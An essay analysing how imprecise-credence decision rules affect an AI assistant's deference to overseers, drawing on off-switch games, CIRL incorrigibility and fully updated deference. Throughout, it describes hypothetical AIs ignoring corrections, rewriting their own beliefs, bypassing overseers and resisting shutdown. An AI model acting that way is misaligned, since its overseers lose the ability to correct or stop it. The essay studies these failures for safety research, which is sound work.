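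The agent can buy the mixed option now for 0.40, which is worth 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. Or it can see the coin first and then either buy for 0.35 or take 0.05 for certain. Whichever way the coin lands, the payment then depends only on the event, so its expected value ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, and buying is worth between −0.10 and 0.40. An agent following the worst-case rule therefore takes the 0.05. Yet a fixed plan to look at the coin and then buy regardless of the result would be worth 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15.

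The two ways of choosing come apart because they look for the worst case at different times. With E for the event, the payment's lower expectation is

min over P of [½P(E) + ½(1 − P(E))] = 0.5

before the toss. If the agent instead takes the worst case after each outcome and averages the results, it gets

½ × min P(E) + ½ × min (1 − P(E)) = 0.25.

The first calculation uses one distribution for the whole plan, and a distribution that lowers the expected value on heads raises it on tails. The second uses the worst distribution for heads and the worst for tails, which can differ. With a single prior, there is only one distribution to use, so the two calculations agree.

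Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* defines two properties of agents. A dynamically consistent agent is willing, at every later point, to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. A consequentialist agent, in the sense used here, decides at each point by considering only what can still happen, not past actions or payoffs it might have had. An agent that maximizes expected utility with a single prior has both properties. Together they amount to Savage's sure-thing principle, that payoffs two options have in common shouldn't affect which one you prefer. Ellsberg's urn preferences violate that principle, so an agent that has them must give up some dynamic consistency or some consequentialism.

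### An assistant with two supervisors

Suppose Alice and her partner Ben share supervision of the assistant, and a coin toss tomorrow morning decides who is on duty. Whoever it is will tell the assistant to change the itinerary. Following this correction is worth 10 if it comes from the one who knows the destination well and −4 if it comes from the other. Ignoring it is worth 0. The assistant doesn't know which of them knows the destination well, and its credence q that it is Alice can be anything from 0 to 1.

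Today, a plan to accept the correction from whoever is on duty is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = 3 under every distribution. Tomorrow the assistant sees a name. If it is Alice's, accepting is worth 14q − 4, which could be anything from −4 to 10. The range is the same if it is Ben's. In either case, the worst-case rule then requires the assistant to ignore the correction.

The assistant can also commit itself tonight in two ways. It can give the person on duty direct control of the itinerary, so that corrections take effect automatically. This is worth 2, after a loss of 1 from setting it up. Or it can buy non-refundable tickets for the present itinerary, which is worth 1 and leaves nothing to correct.

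Economists and philosophers distinguish three kinds of agent by how they deal with a later self that may disagree. A naive agent picks the best plan and assumes it will follow that plan. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later do and picks the best of the plans it will follow. A resolute agent picks the best plan and sticks to it.

| Agent | What it does tonight | What happens tomorrow | Value |
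|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Leaves things open | It ignores the correction | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Hands over direct control | The correction takes effect | 2 |
| Sophisticated, if it can't hand over control | Buys the tickets | Nothing is left to correct | 1 |
| Resolute | Leaves things open | It accepts the correction | 3 |

These values hold under every distribution in the set. Likewise, in Seidenfeld's example, the naive agent looks at the coin expecting 0.15 and ends up with 0.05, the sophisticated agent buys at once for 0.10, and the resolute agent gets 0.15.

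The naive assistant is the most worrying for an overseer. If Alice asks it tonight whether it will accept a correction, it says yes and means it, so a test of its honesty would not reveal the problem. It also has no reason to modify itself, since it expects no conflict.

The sophisticated assistant acts now to bind its later self, but not always in its overseers' favour. It hands over control if doing so loses less than 2, and otherwise rushes the purchase through before anyone comes on duty. A designer who expects this kind of agent should therefore keep the loss from handing over control small and make it hard for the agent to finish the job early.

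If the sophisticated assistant can edit itself, it can also replace its credal set with a single prior that puts q between 2/7 and 5/7. Its later self will then accept a correction from either person. Such an edit is better than handing over direct control if it loses less than 1. Removing the imprecision would make the assistant more deferential here, because the imprecision would otherwise make its later self refuse correction.

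A single prior doesn't guarantee deference, though. An assistant with q fixed at 0.9 plans tonight to accept Alice's correction and ignore Ben's, and tomorrow it does so. It acts consistently, but it ignores Ben even if he is the one who knows the destination.

The resolute assistant does best and needs no binding. Ye generalises this advantage in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. More evidence makes more plans available. For example, someone who checks the forecast can take an umbrella regardless, but can also take one only if the forecast is for rain. An agent that is certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand therefore never does worse by getting more free evidence, even if it doesn't maximise expected utility. The assistant that would have given something up to avoid hearing Alice compare a new hotel with the Grand or the Park could, if resolute, plan to book whatever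 she said and lose nothing by listening.

But a resolute assistant keeps to whatever plan it made. If it resolved last night to ignore Ben, it will ignore him, and if it resolved to accept changes to the itinerary, it may have no plan for an instruction to stop the project. It is also unclear why the assistant should feel bound by its plan the next day, when ignoring the correction is better according to the rule it uses.

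### Elga's two bets

That difficulty is central to a well-known argument that credences should never be imprecise. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) considers two bets on a proposition H, offered one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent cares only about money, knows in advance that both bets will be offered, and learns nothing about H between the offers. Accepting both bets guarantees $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever the agent thinks of H.

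An agent with a single credence p never makes this mistake. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p, which is attractive when p is below 0.6, and Bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is attractive when p is above 0.4, so at least one bet is attractive whatever p is. If the agent instead has a credal set running from 0.1 to 0.8, A is worth between −5 and 12.5 and B between −7.5 and 10. When each choice is evaluated separately, maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent to refuse A and then refuse B.

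The same problem arises in the example with two supervisors. Maximality permits the assistant to refuse Alice if she is on duty and to refuse Ben if he is, even though, under every distribution, refusing whoever is on duty is worth 0 and accepting is worth 3.

Elga considers several rules that would forbid refusing both bets and rejects them all. Under one rule, the agent bets according to the midpoint of its interval, here 0.45. It would then value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. But if the evidence is too vague to justify an exact credence, it is hard to see how that evidence could justify an exact price.

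Alternatively, the agent's beliefs could narrow to fit what it has done, so that refusing A leaves it with a credence of at least 0.6 in H. Elga objects that someone who puts on a rain poncho would then have to become more confident of rain, although choosing a poncho is no evidence about the weather. This would be a bad habit in a supervised AI, because each time the assistant ignored Alice, it would think less of her judgement without having learned anything about it.

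The agent could also plan to accept B when it refuses A, and later accept B because it planned to. Elga imagines Sally, who is offered B after refusing A in one situation and is offered only B in another. Her beliefs and the money at stake are the same in both, and she cares only about money, so rationality can't require her to accept B in one and not in the other. Elga says a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. The same objection applies to a rule that forbids refusing both A and B in sequence but allows each refusal separately.

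Elga reports that Isaac Levi accepts the consequence, holding that a rational agent with imprecise credences has no duty to choose as if the same distribution were correct every time. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga offers only an appeal to intuition against this, and that one popular rule doesn't have the consequence. Suppose a worst-case agent is certain that it will choose rationally when Bet B arrives. If it has accepted A, it will accept B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while A alone could be worth −$5. If it has refused A, it will refuse B too and end up with nothing. Accepting A therefore leads to a certain $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so the agent accepts both bets.

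Chandler proves that this works for any range of credences in H, provided the agent knows its own beliefs and will remember what it did. E-admissibility has no such guarantee. Suppose the agent's set contains one distribution that assigns H probability 1 and another that assigns it probability 0, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse B later. Under the first distribution, refusing A is worth 7.5 and accepting it is worth −2.5, so the agent may refuse A. When B is offered, the agent may refuse it too, under the second distribution.

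Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, also defends a rule that gives the right answer about Elga's bets, but then constructs a more elaborate sequence that is harder for imprecise agents to handle. Chandler's result gives an overseer little protection, as the case of the two supervisors shows. A worst-case agent with foresight avoids Elga's trap because accepting A turns B into a hedge. The assistant has no hedge once it knows who is on duty. If it can neither hand over control nor buy tickets tonight, it can only foresee that it will refuse.

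### Repairs that change the beliefs

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a repair that keeps consequentialism but restricts which credal sets an agent may have. The set must be rectangular, which means that if the agent will learn the answer to some question, the set must contain every combination of one member's probabilities for the answers with, for each answer, any member's probabilities given that answer. Evaluating a plan by its worst case at each step then gives the same result as evaluating it by its worst case in advance, because some distribution in the set is the worst one after every answer.

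In Seidenfeld's example, a rectangular set must include a distribution on which the event has probability 0.25 if the coin lands heads and 0.75 if it lands tails. This lowers the mixed option's lower expectation from 0.5 to 0.25. The agent no longer wants to buy the option at either price, so it plans to look at the coin and take the 0.05, and it does so. The agent is now consistent because it treats a fair coin as possible evidence about an unrelated event.

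The restriction can also discard knowledge. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn like Ellsberg's, with thirty black balls and sixty that are red or yellow, and the agent will learn whether it is yellow. The probability that the ball isn't yellow runs from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability that it is black given that it isn't yellow. A rectangular set allows every combination of these two probabilities, so the probability of black runs from 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows that a third of the balls are black. Siniscalchi notes that this approach has been the most popular in applications and that it necessarily limits the attitudes to ambiguity an agent can have.

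In the case of the two supervisors, the repair removes the conflict by making the assistant stop deferring. The set now includes a distribution under which the coin always picks the person who doesn't know the destination. Accepting the correction therefore has a lower expectation of −4 both tonight and tomorrow, so the assistant buys the tickets. It has no reason to modify itself, because its later self would also ignore both supervisors.

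Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. Their agent updates in whatever way makes its original plan still look best, which in the simple cases here means discarding the priors that would overturn it. If the assistant planned to accept corrections and then sees Alice's name, it discards every distribution with q below 2/7. If it sees Ben's, it discards every distribution with q above 5/7. Accepting then has a lower expectation of exactly 0, level with refusing, so the plan survives, though only as a tie. (The infra-Bayesian update belongs to the same family, because it too depends on the agent's policy.)

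This repair preserves the assistant's deference and gives it no motive to remove its imprecision, but it makes it harder for the overseers to find out what the assistant believes. If Ben asks how likely it is that he knows the destination, the assistant's answer depends on what it had planned to do if he turned up, so with a different plan and the same evidence it would have given him a different answer.

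### Is the inconsistency a reason to give up imprecision?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think these problems discredit the whole attempt to treat ambiguity aversion as rational. Naive agents can end up with an option that pays less in every case than another they could have had. Sophisticated agents avoid information, and agents that update to fit their plans let money they have already spent affect their decisions.

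Their example of the last uses the same kind of urn. The agent can pay a fee to add a prize of 10 if the ball is yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow, and if not, it bets on black or red for a prize of 10. At a fee of 3, the best plan under the worst-case rule is to pay and bet on red, which is worth 20/3 − 3, or about 3.67. If the fee is above 10/3, the best plan is not to pay and to bet on black. So after the same news, the agent bets on a different colour depending on whether it paid a fee it can't get back. To make itself bet on red, it has to discard every prior that gives red less than one chance in six.

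Siniscalchi replies that giving up consequentialism means accepting this dependence on context, and that disliking it is a matter of taste. But he too finds it troubling that an agent would perceive ambiguity differently after getting the same information in two different situations.

His reply about information is stronger. An agent that avoids evidence is trading the value of the evidence against the value of committing itself, and an agent that could commit to any plan would never lose by learning more. He illustrates this with a choice between betting on red and betting against it, for a prize of 10. Without any news, the agent bets against red, and the lower expectation of that bet is about 3.3. If it will first learn whether the ball is yellow, its best plan is to bet against red if the ball is yellow and on red if it isn't. This plan pays out on red or yellow and is worth about 6.7.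 But when the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the worst-case rule makes it bet against red anyway, so it can still expect only about 3.3. The news therefore adds nothing, though it would add about 3.3 if the agent could commit to the plan.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that commitment can be sensible, as when a smoker flushes away his cigarettes because he can't argue himself out of the urge. But they argue that a credal set is a model someone adopts to think clearly about uncertainty, and a person who dislikes its implications can change it. Siniscalchi answers that the preferences under discussion are the ones people still have after reflection, so there is nothing left to change.

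Siniscalchi seems to have the better argument about people, but the objection is stronger for an AI, because a designer chooses its decision rule and a system able to rewrite itself could later change that rule. The sophisticated assistant that replaces its credal set with a single prior does what Al-Najjar and Weinstein say a reasonable agent would do.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with much of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism but directs it at ambiguity aversion rather than imprecise beliefs. If an agent prefers one option to another only when it is better under every prior, and updates each prior separately, its preferences don't reverse in this way. A plan that is better under every prior after each possible answer is also better under every prior beforehand. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say their critique doesn't cover incomplete preferences of this sort,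 or minimax regret.

### Would the agent fill the gaps itself?

Nehring then raises a problem for his own side. An agent with incomplete preferences has to choose something, so why shouldn't it fill the gaps, arbitrarily if necessary, and become an ordinary expected-utility maximiser?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences would gain by completing them. They picture the agent as a committee in which every member can veto a change. Each veto protects the member who uses it, but together the vetoes block changes that would leave everyone better off over time. The members can therefore gain by each agreeing to give up some vetoes if the others do the same, using randomization to share the benefits if necessary. A committee that makes enough of these contracts behaves as if it had complete preferences.

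The earlier hotel and restaurant decisions, where consulting Alice is the default, show how this could undo deference. When each consultation costs 15, one member vetoes dropping the hotel consultation and the other vetoes dropping the restaurant one. Both members would gain from dropping the two together, and a contract to do so would end the consultations.

At a cost of 10, no such contract is available. The two consultations are together worth 8 − 2 = 6 under each prior, and no other combination is better under both, so a member who stood to lose would veto the change. The pressure to complete preferences removes only the consultations at costs above 13. An assistant that gives the two priors equal weight also stops consulting above 13, so these are exactly the consultations that rested on imprecision alone.

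In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen replies that an agent can avoid such losses without completing its preferences. It has to compare whole plans, exclude any plan that is worse than another by its own preferences, and keep excluding those plans as it acts. At a cost of 15, this stops the assistant from consulting Alice about both bookings but still allows it to consult her about one, which the assistant with equal weights would never do. After consulting her about the hotel, it remembers this and doesn't consult her about the restaurant, even though its preferences are still incomplete.

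Elga would presumably object, as he did with Sally, that the past shouldn't matter to an agent that cares only about outcomes. This seems a weak objection to a design, because an engineer can give a system a memory and a rule that uses it, whether or not perfect rationality requires such a rule. A coin poses a bigger problem for Petersen's assistant. At any cost above 13, tossing a coin to decide between booking the hotel and dropping both ideas is better under both priors than consulting Alice about the hotel alone. The assistant is then no longer permitted to consult her, even though the gap between booking and dropping the idea remains.

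Nehring uses a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods to argue against filling gaps arbitrarily. Following the right faith is worth 9, following a wrong one −11, and following any faith −1 if there is no god. A secular life is worth −10 if one of the gods exists and 0 if none does. Blaise is tempted to pick a faith and act as if its god were reasonably likely. But the evidence for each god is the same, so nothing favours his choice over the others. Choosing at random among m faiths is worth −11 + 20/m if one of the gods exists, so with more than twenty faiths it is worse than a secular life whether or not there is a god. An assistant that settled on one of many equally supported accounts of what Alice wants would be reasoning as Blaise was tempted to.

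Petersen's argument removes the pressure to fill the gaps but gives the agent no reason to keep them. Suppose an assistant that follows maximality considers rewriting itself to use only one of its priors. Judged by that prior, the rewritten assistant will always choose as well as possible, so no alternative is better under every prior, and maximality permits the change. At a consultation cost of 10, an assistant that happened to keep only the optimistic prior would from then on book hotels without asking Alice. Bewley's rule does better if the default is for the assistant to leave itself as it is, because every prior would then have to favour the change. Thornley's proposal needs similar protection, since an agent trained to have preference gaps between shutdown times is safe only as long as it keeps them.

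## Mistakes about the overseer

The assistant can be unsure both what the booking is worth to Alice and whether her answer, if consulted, will reflect that. Uncertainty about the booking's worth is a reason to defer to her, because she may stop a bad booking, but uncertainty about her answer is a reason not to, because she may stop a good one. A wider credal set can therefore make the assistant more or less willing to defer, depending on which uncertainty it represents.

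### Misleading signals

Neth argues that an assistant might bypass Alice even if it has a single prior, maximises expected utility and is certain to update correctly. It only has to think that her answer might mislead it. The cause could be a bad phone line, which can be fixed, but she might also lie for strategic reasons or deceive herself about what she likes.

Neth's example is the confident assistant, which spreads U evenly from −10 to 90 and values booking without asking at 40. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability e, handing over is worth

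40.5(1 − e) − 0.5e = 40.5 − 41e.

If e is above about 1.2%, the assistant therefore books without asking. Nearly all the loss comes from good bookings that Alice wrongly blocks, because good bookings are nine times as common as bad ones and matter nine times as much on average.

An overseer might be more reliable than that, but Neth points out that a more confident assistant would still bypass her. If U is spread evenly from −1 to 99, an error rate of about one in ten thousand is enough for the assistant to do so.

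A referee objected that an assistant with good reason to doubt Alice's answer shouldn't always follow it. Neth agrees, provided the assistant has a reasonable prior. But designers wanted the assistant to be uncertain about its objective because they couldn't write down what people want, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down. If Alice can err, whether she can stop the assistant depends on that prior. Neth borrows an example from Stuart Russell in which an AI is confident in a plan that would halt climate change but permanently turn the sky orange, and might carry it out without asking anyone.

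Clark (2026) claims in *The Veto Variable* that an agent uncertain of its objective prefers to keep a human veto if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational.

Misleading signals don't give an assistant with a single prior a reason to avoid *asking*. At an error rate of 2%, handing over is worth 39.68, but hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is worth 40, because the assistant would make the booking no matter what she said. Neth calls this willingness to listen "cold comfort".

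### When the error rate is imprecise

If the assistant is certain that Alice's error rate is 1%, handing over is worth 40.09, so it hands over. It does the same if it has a single prior spread evenly over error rates from 0 to 2%, because only the average error rate affects the expected value.

Now let its credal set contain every error rate from 0 to 2%. Handing over is worth between 39.68 and 40.5, while booking without asking is worth 40 throughout. The worst-case rule compares 39.68 with 40, and the assistant books alone. The rules disagree about this case:

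| Rule | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Worst-case | Books without asking |
| Hurwicz | Hands over if α is below about 0.61 |
| Minimax regret, without coin tosses | Hands over |
| E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance | May do either |

Minimax regret favours handing over because its maximum regret is 0.32, compared with 0.5 for booking alone. Under Bewley's rule, the assistant keeps to its default, whether that is handing over or booking alone.

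For an assistant that judges each option by its worst case, more imprecision about Alice's reliability can only reduce deference. A wider range of error rates lowers the worst case for handing the decision to her but doesn't change the value of booking alone. Imprecision about what she wants can increase deference, because it lowers the worst case for booking alone.

The two can be combined. Suppose the assistant gives weight 1 − w to the confident prior and lets the remaining w go to any distribution on the range from −10 to 90, while e can still be anything up to 2%. The lower expectations are

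booking: 40 − 50w,

handing over: 39.68(1 − w) − 0.2w.

Handing over is better once w exceeds about 3%, so a little imprecision about Alice's wishes is enough to offset this much doubt about her answers. But if a designer made only the error rate imprecise, the assistant would bypass Alice.

The worst-case assistant would also give up as much as 0.32 to book before she can reply. If she says no, booking is worth −5 if she never errs and about 2.8 if she errs 2% of the time, so the worst-case rule makes the assistant obey. The assistant can foresee this, so asking has the same lower expectation as handing over. An assistant certain that she errs 2% of the time would let her reply and then ignore her "no".

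### When the model itself is wrong

The assistant in these examples has at least considered the correct error rate. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines AIs whose programmers have made mistakes they don't know about. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.)

In his main example, a human recommends actions and the AI decides whether to follow them. A safe action earns 1. A risky action either earns 2 or loses 50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the AI's reward function contains a sign error that turns the loss of 50 into a gain of 54. The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it expects to gain at least 2.

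The risky action is disastrous in half of these cases, or 5% of all games, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. The reward in any game is at most 2, so the expected reward is negative whatever the human does.

Adding a shutdown command helps only if the AI is programmed to obey it automatically, because the faulty AI otherwise has no reason to obey. With automatic obedience, the human can recommend the safe action and shut down any AI that takes the risky one, for an expected reward of 0.9. But the faulty AI avoids the state in which the command works if it can reach its goal another way.

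Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even a correctly programmed AI shut down instead of doing anything useful. The second is a reward equal to what the AI would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the command leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the AI slightly better off, for example because it can reuse the parts of the shutdown mechanism.

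He adds that a wrong prior over what the human wants would cause the same problems. The theorems about deference assume that the AI's updated beliefs are correct, and here they aren't.

An AI with a bad model of the human can also pass a test that Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed for detecting one. The AI obeys the human for a trial period and then acts on its own judgement only if its model predicted her choices accurately. Suppose the AI mistakenly represents two of her actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. It sees her choose "the action" every time, as it predicted, so it passes. From then on it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the AI may ignore shutdown instructions forever.

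### Would a set that contains the truth help?

Suppose the AI with the sign error instead has a credal set containing both the correct reward function and the faulty one. The human recommends the safe action. If the correct function is right, she almost certainly did so because the risky action would lose 50. If the faulty one is right, the risky action is always better, so her recommendation was a slip and reveals nothing. The expected values are then:

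| Action | Correct function | Faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | about −50 | 28 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 |

The worst-case rule selects the safe action. Minimax regret does too, since the safe action falls short of the best action by at most 27, while the risky one can fall short by 51. E-admissibility and maximality permit both actions, so they still permit the disaster. If the human recommends the risky action, that action is better under both functions, and every rule selects it.

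A single prior could also fix this case. Carey's AI assumes that the human chooses at random less than 1% of the time, so the human is at least a hundred times as likely to recommend the safe action under the correct function as under the faulty one. An AI that started with a credence of only 0.6% in the correct function would obey. Most of the improvement comes from including the correct function at all, and imprecision makes a difference only if the AI would otherwise have given that function almost no weight.

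Including the truth in the set doesn't guarantee obedience under the worst-case rule either. If we add a third reward function under which the safe action loses 60 and the risky one breaks even, the worst case becomes −60 for the safe action and about −50 for the risky one, so the AI takes the risk. Minimax regret also switches to the risky action, because the safe one can now fall short by 60. When the set contains the truth, the option chosen by the worst-case rule is guaranteed to be worth at least its lower expectation, but that can be very low.

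Bewley's rule gives a stronger guarantee if the default is to follow the human's instructions. The AI then disobeys only if doing so is better under every model in the set, including the correct one. It therefore never disobeys an instruction when obeying is better under the correct model, however many mistaken models the set contains. But it also follows a mistaken instruction if obeying is at least as good as disobeying under even one model.

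No decision rule can fix the case where the AI confuses two actions. Every distribution in its credal set treats them as one action, so none is correct. Adding more distributions of the same kind doesn't help, and the set can include only possibilities that the AI can represent.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The AI should have no incentive to remove the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the AI's prior, reward function and categories of action are wrong. He also doubts that an AI could be made uncertain about everything that might matter, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. This reasoning is at least as hard for an AI that has to repeat it for every distribution in a set.

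### Longer interactions

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small changes to the off-switch game can remove the AI's willingness to shut down. It relaxes the assumptions that the game has one round, that the human is rational, and that giving feedback is no burden to her.

In their example, the game has 100 rounds and the AI can perform two actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth 1. The AI proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. It would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on and propose the second action, which could earn 99.

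Imprecision wouldn't change this, because under any distribution, letting a rational human decide about the second action is at least as good as shutting down. Freedman and Gleave's solution is to give the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she still chooses "shut down", the AI can infer that nothing else it might do is worthwhile either.

That inference assumes that the human doesn't make mistakes. People find it harder to judge a long plan than a single action, so the longer the plan, the more likely she is to err and the more willing the AI becomes to disregard her. Telling the AI that she never errs would preserve its deference, but Freedman and Gleave warn that the AI would then learn the wrong lesson each time she mistakenly approved something harmful.

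The post suggests asking the overseer only about small, simple steps, though the number of questions then grows with the length of the task. In a comment, a reader doubts that small steps are safe to judge, because someone who approved every bit an AI sent over an internet connection would have no idea what she was approving.

The same commenter argues that human irrationality is mostly harmless if the AI knows exactly how the human errs, and that the real danger is a wrong model of her errors or a wrong prior over her values. A reply suggests keeping several models of the human in play, or using a method that doesn't need a model of how likely each response is. A credal set of error rates would be one way to keep several models, but a range of 0 to 2% was enough to make a worst-case assistant bypass Alice.

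Freedman and Gleave also find some grounds for optimism, because the AIs that fail their test usually pause or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. An overseer might be able to accept this if she doesn't need the machine to be off.

### A rational overseer who can't see everything

An overseer who reasons without error may still lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that in this situation, the AI can do best by sometimes acting without consulting her, even though both want the same outcome and consulting her carries no penalty.

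In their example, Alice wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code, discard it, or ask Alice whether to run it. Discarding the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

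| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so Alice says no. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she says yes. The expected payoff is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. Alice gives the same answers as before, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of strategies does as well. The assistant is right to bypass her for legacy code, because she would block the code on the version where it works and approve it on the version where it fails.

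Making the assistant's beliefs about her computer imprecise wouldn't make it ask. When it has legacy code, running the code is worth 4p − 1 and asking is worth −(1 − p), where p is its credence that she has version 1.0. If p ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, asking is worse than both running the code and discarding it under every distribution. An assistant that chooses by the worst case discards the code without telling her, because running it could be worth −0.2.

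The original off-switch theorem is a special case of Garber and colleagues' results. The assistant can always defer to Alice without losing anything if it knows nothing relevant that she doesn't, and it never needs to defer if she knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving Alice more information can make the assistant defer less.

In a variation of the example, the operating system has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When Alice can see only the first digit, the best policy is for the assistant always to ask, which gives an expected payoff of 1. When she can see the whole number, the best policy is for it to ask about one type of code and run the other immediately, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. Her extra information lets them run the code in every case but the worst one, but only if the assistant sometimes runs code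 without asking.

The assistant could avoid this problem by telling Alice what it knows. In the first example, one word, "legacy" or "modern", would be enough. She would then approve only code that works, for an expected payoff of 2, and the assistant could always defer. But a message that conveys only part of what the assistant knows can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message changes the best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

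This is partly because a request for approval also gives Alice information. If the assistant asks only about modern code, she can infer from a request that the code is modern. Anything that changes what the assistant needs to communicate can therefore change when it asks. However, deference also declines in examples where Alice draws no such inference.

Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant could be a threat even if it bypasses Alice only when this maximises the payoff it shares with her. That payoff may leave out some of what she cares about, so the policy that maximises it may not be the one she would want. They leave open how often examples like theirs arise in practice.

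### Several agents and one overseer

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study AIs that would each defer to a human if they were working alone. They use the model in which the human's mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, with β measuring how erratic she is. For an agent whose prior over an action's value is normal with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that waiting for her is at least as good as acting or stopping exactly when

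|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

In their example, a company has two advertising campaigns, each run by a separate agent under the same marketing manager. An agent can launch its campaign, cancel it, or wait for the manager to decide. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other agent's to be worth −0.48, with a variance of 1. Since β is 1, the threshold is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other's campaign were cancelled.

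If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table shows what each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first. Cancelling is never the best choice for either agent.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

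If both agents wait, the first expects 0.39, but it would expect 0.41 by launching. Once it launches, the second prefers to launch too, because it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. Neither then has a reason to change, so both bypass the manager, although each expects a much worse result than if both had waited. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to do badly.

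If the value of two agents' actions together is the sum of their separate values, one agent's action doesn't affect what the other gains by waiting. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the group then defers if and only if each agent would defer alone. This can fail if the actions interact even slightly. Suppose an agent values its own action at 0.4 on average, and a joint launch is worth 0.15 more than the sum of its parts. If the other agent is going to launch, this agent's launch adds 0.55 on average, which is above the threshold, so it launches too.

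These failures depend on the manager's mistakes. If she always picked the best of the options left to her, waiting would be at least as good as launching or cancelling for every possible value of the campaigns, whatever the other agent did. Waiting would therefore also be at least as good under every distribution in a credal set.

However, AIs don't always defer less to less reliable overseers. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two robots that are unsure whether their interests conflict. For some combinations of beliefs, a robot becomes more willing to act under supervision as the human becomes less rational, because each robot also responds to what the other will do.

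A single worst-case agent always treats doubt about the manager as a reason not to wait. Suppose an advertising agent knows only that β is between 0.9 and 1.1. A higher β makes waiting worse and doesn't change the value of launching, so the agent acts as if β were 1.1. The threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.45, and the agent launches its campaign without the manager's approval even if the other campaign has been cancelled.

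## How long deference lasts as the AI learns

An assistant that consults Alice also learns from her, so each answer gives it less reason to consult her again. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, for example, eventually stops consulting its mentor. This is convenient if the assistant has learned what Alice wants, but if it has learned something else, it will stop deferring when she most needs to correct it.

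### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this worry into an argument against relying on uncertainty to make an AI defer. Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, and the argument comes from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. In its example, an AI gives equal credence to three objectives that call for very different outcomes. When it starts to pursue one of them, its programmers reach for the off-switch. Because the AI believes they know the right objective, it rules out the one it was pursuing and divides its credence equally between the other two.

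Suppose the AI can now produce 10 units of value by pursuing the right objective, 0 by pursuing the wrong one and 5 by compromising. If it shuts down, people will pursue the right objective themselves and produce 7. Guessing is worth 5 on average, and so is compromising, so the AI should shut down even though people are less capable than it is.

But the AI can also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which objective is right, and then pursue that one. If studying them uses up 1 unit, this plan is worth 9, so the AI resists.

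The argument assumes that the AI can learn the right objective by watching people. A designer might try to block the argument by making the AI believe that no observation could tell the two objectives apart. But that belief would also remove the AI's reason to defer. Shutting down was worth 7 only because people would go on to pursue whichever objective was right, and if their behaviour depends on the objective in this way, the AI can learn the objective by watching them.

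The AI must also expect to be better than people at pursuing the objective once it knows what the objective is. If people could produce 9.5, the AI would still shut down. It must also realise all this in advance, which gives it a reason to resist today, while it is still uncertain.

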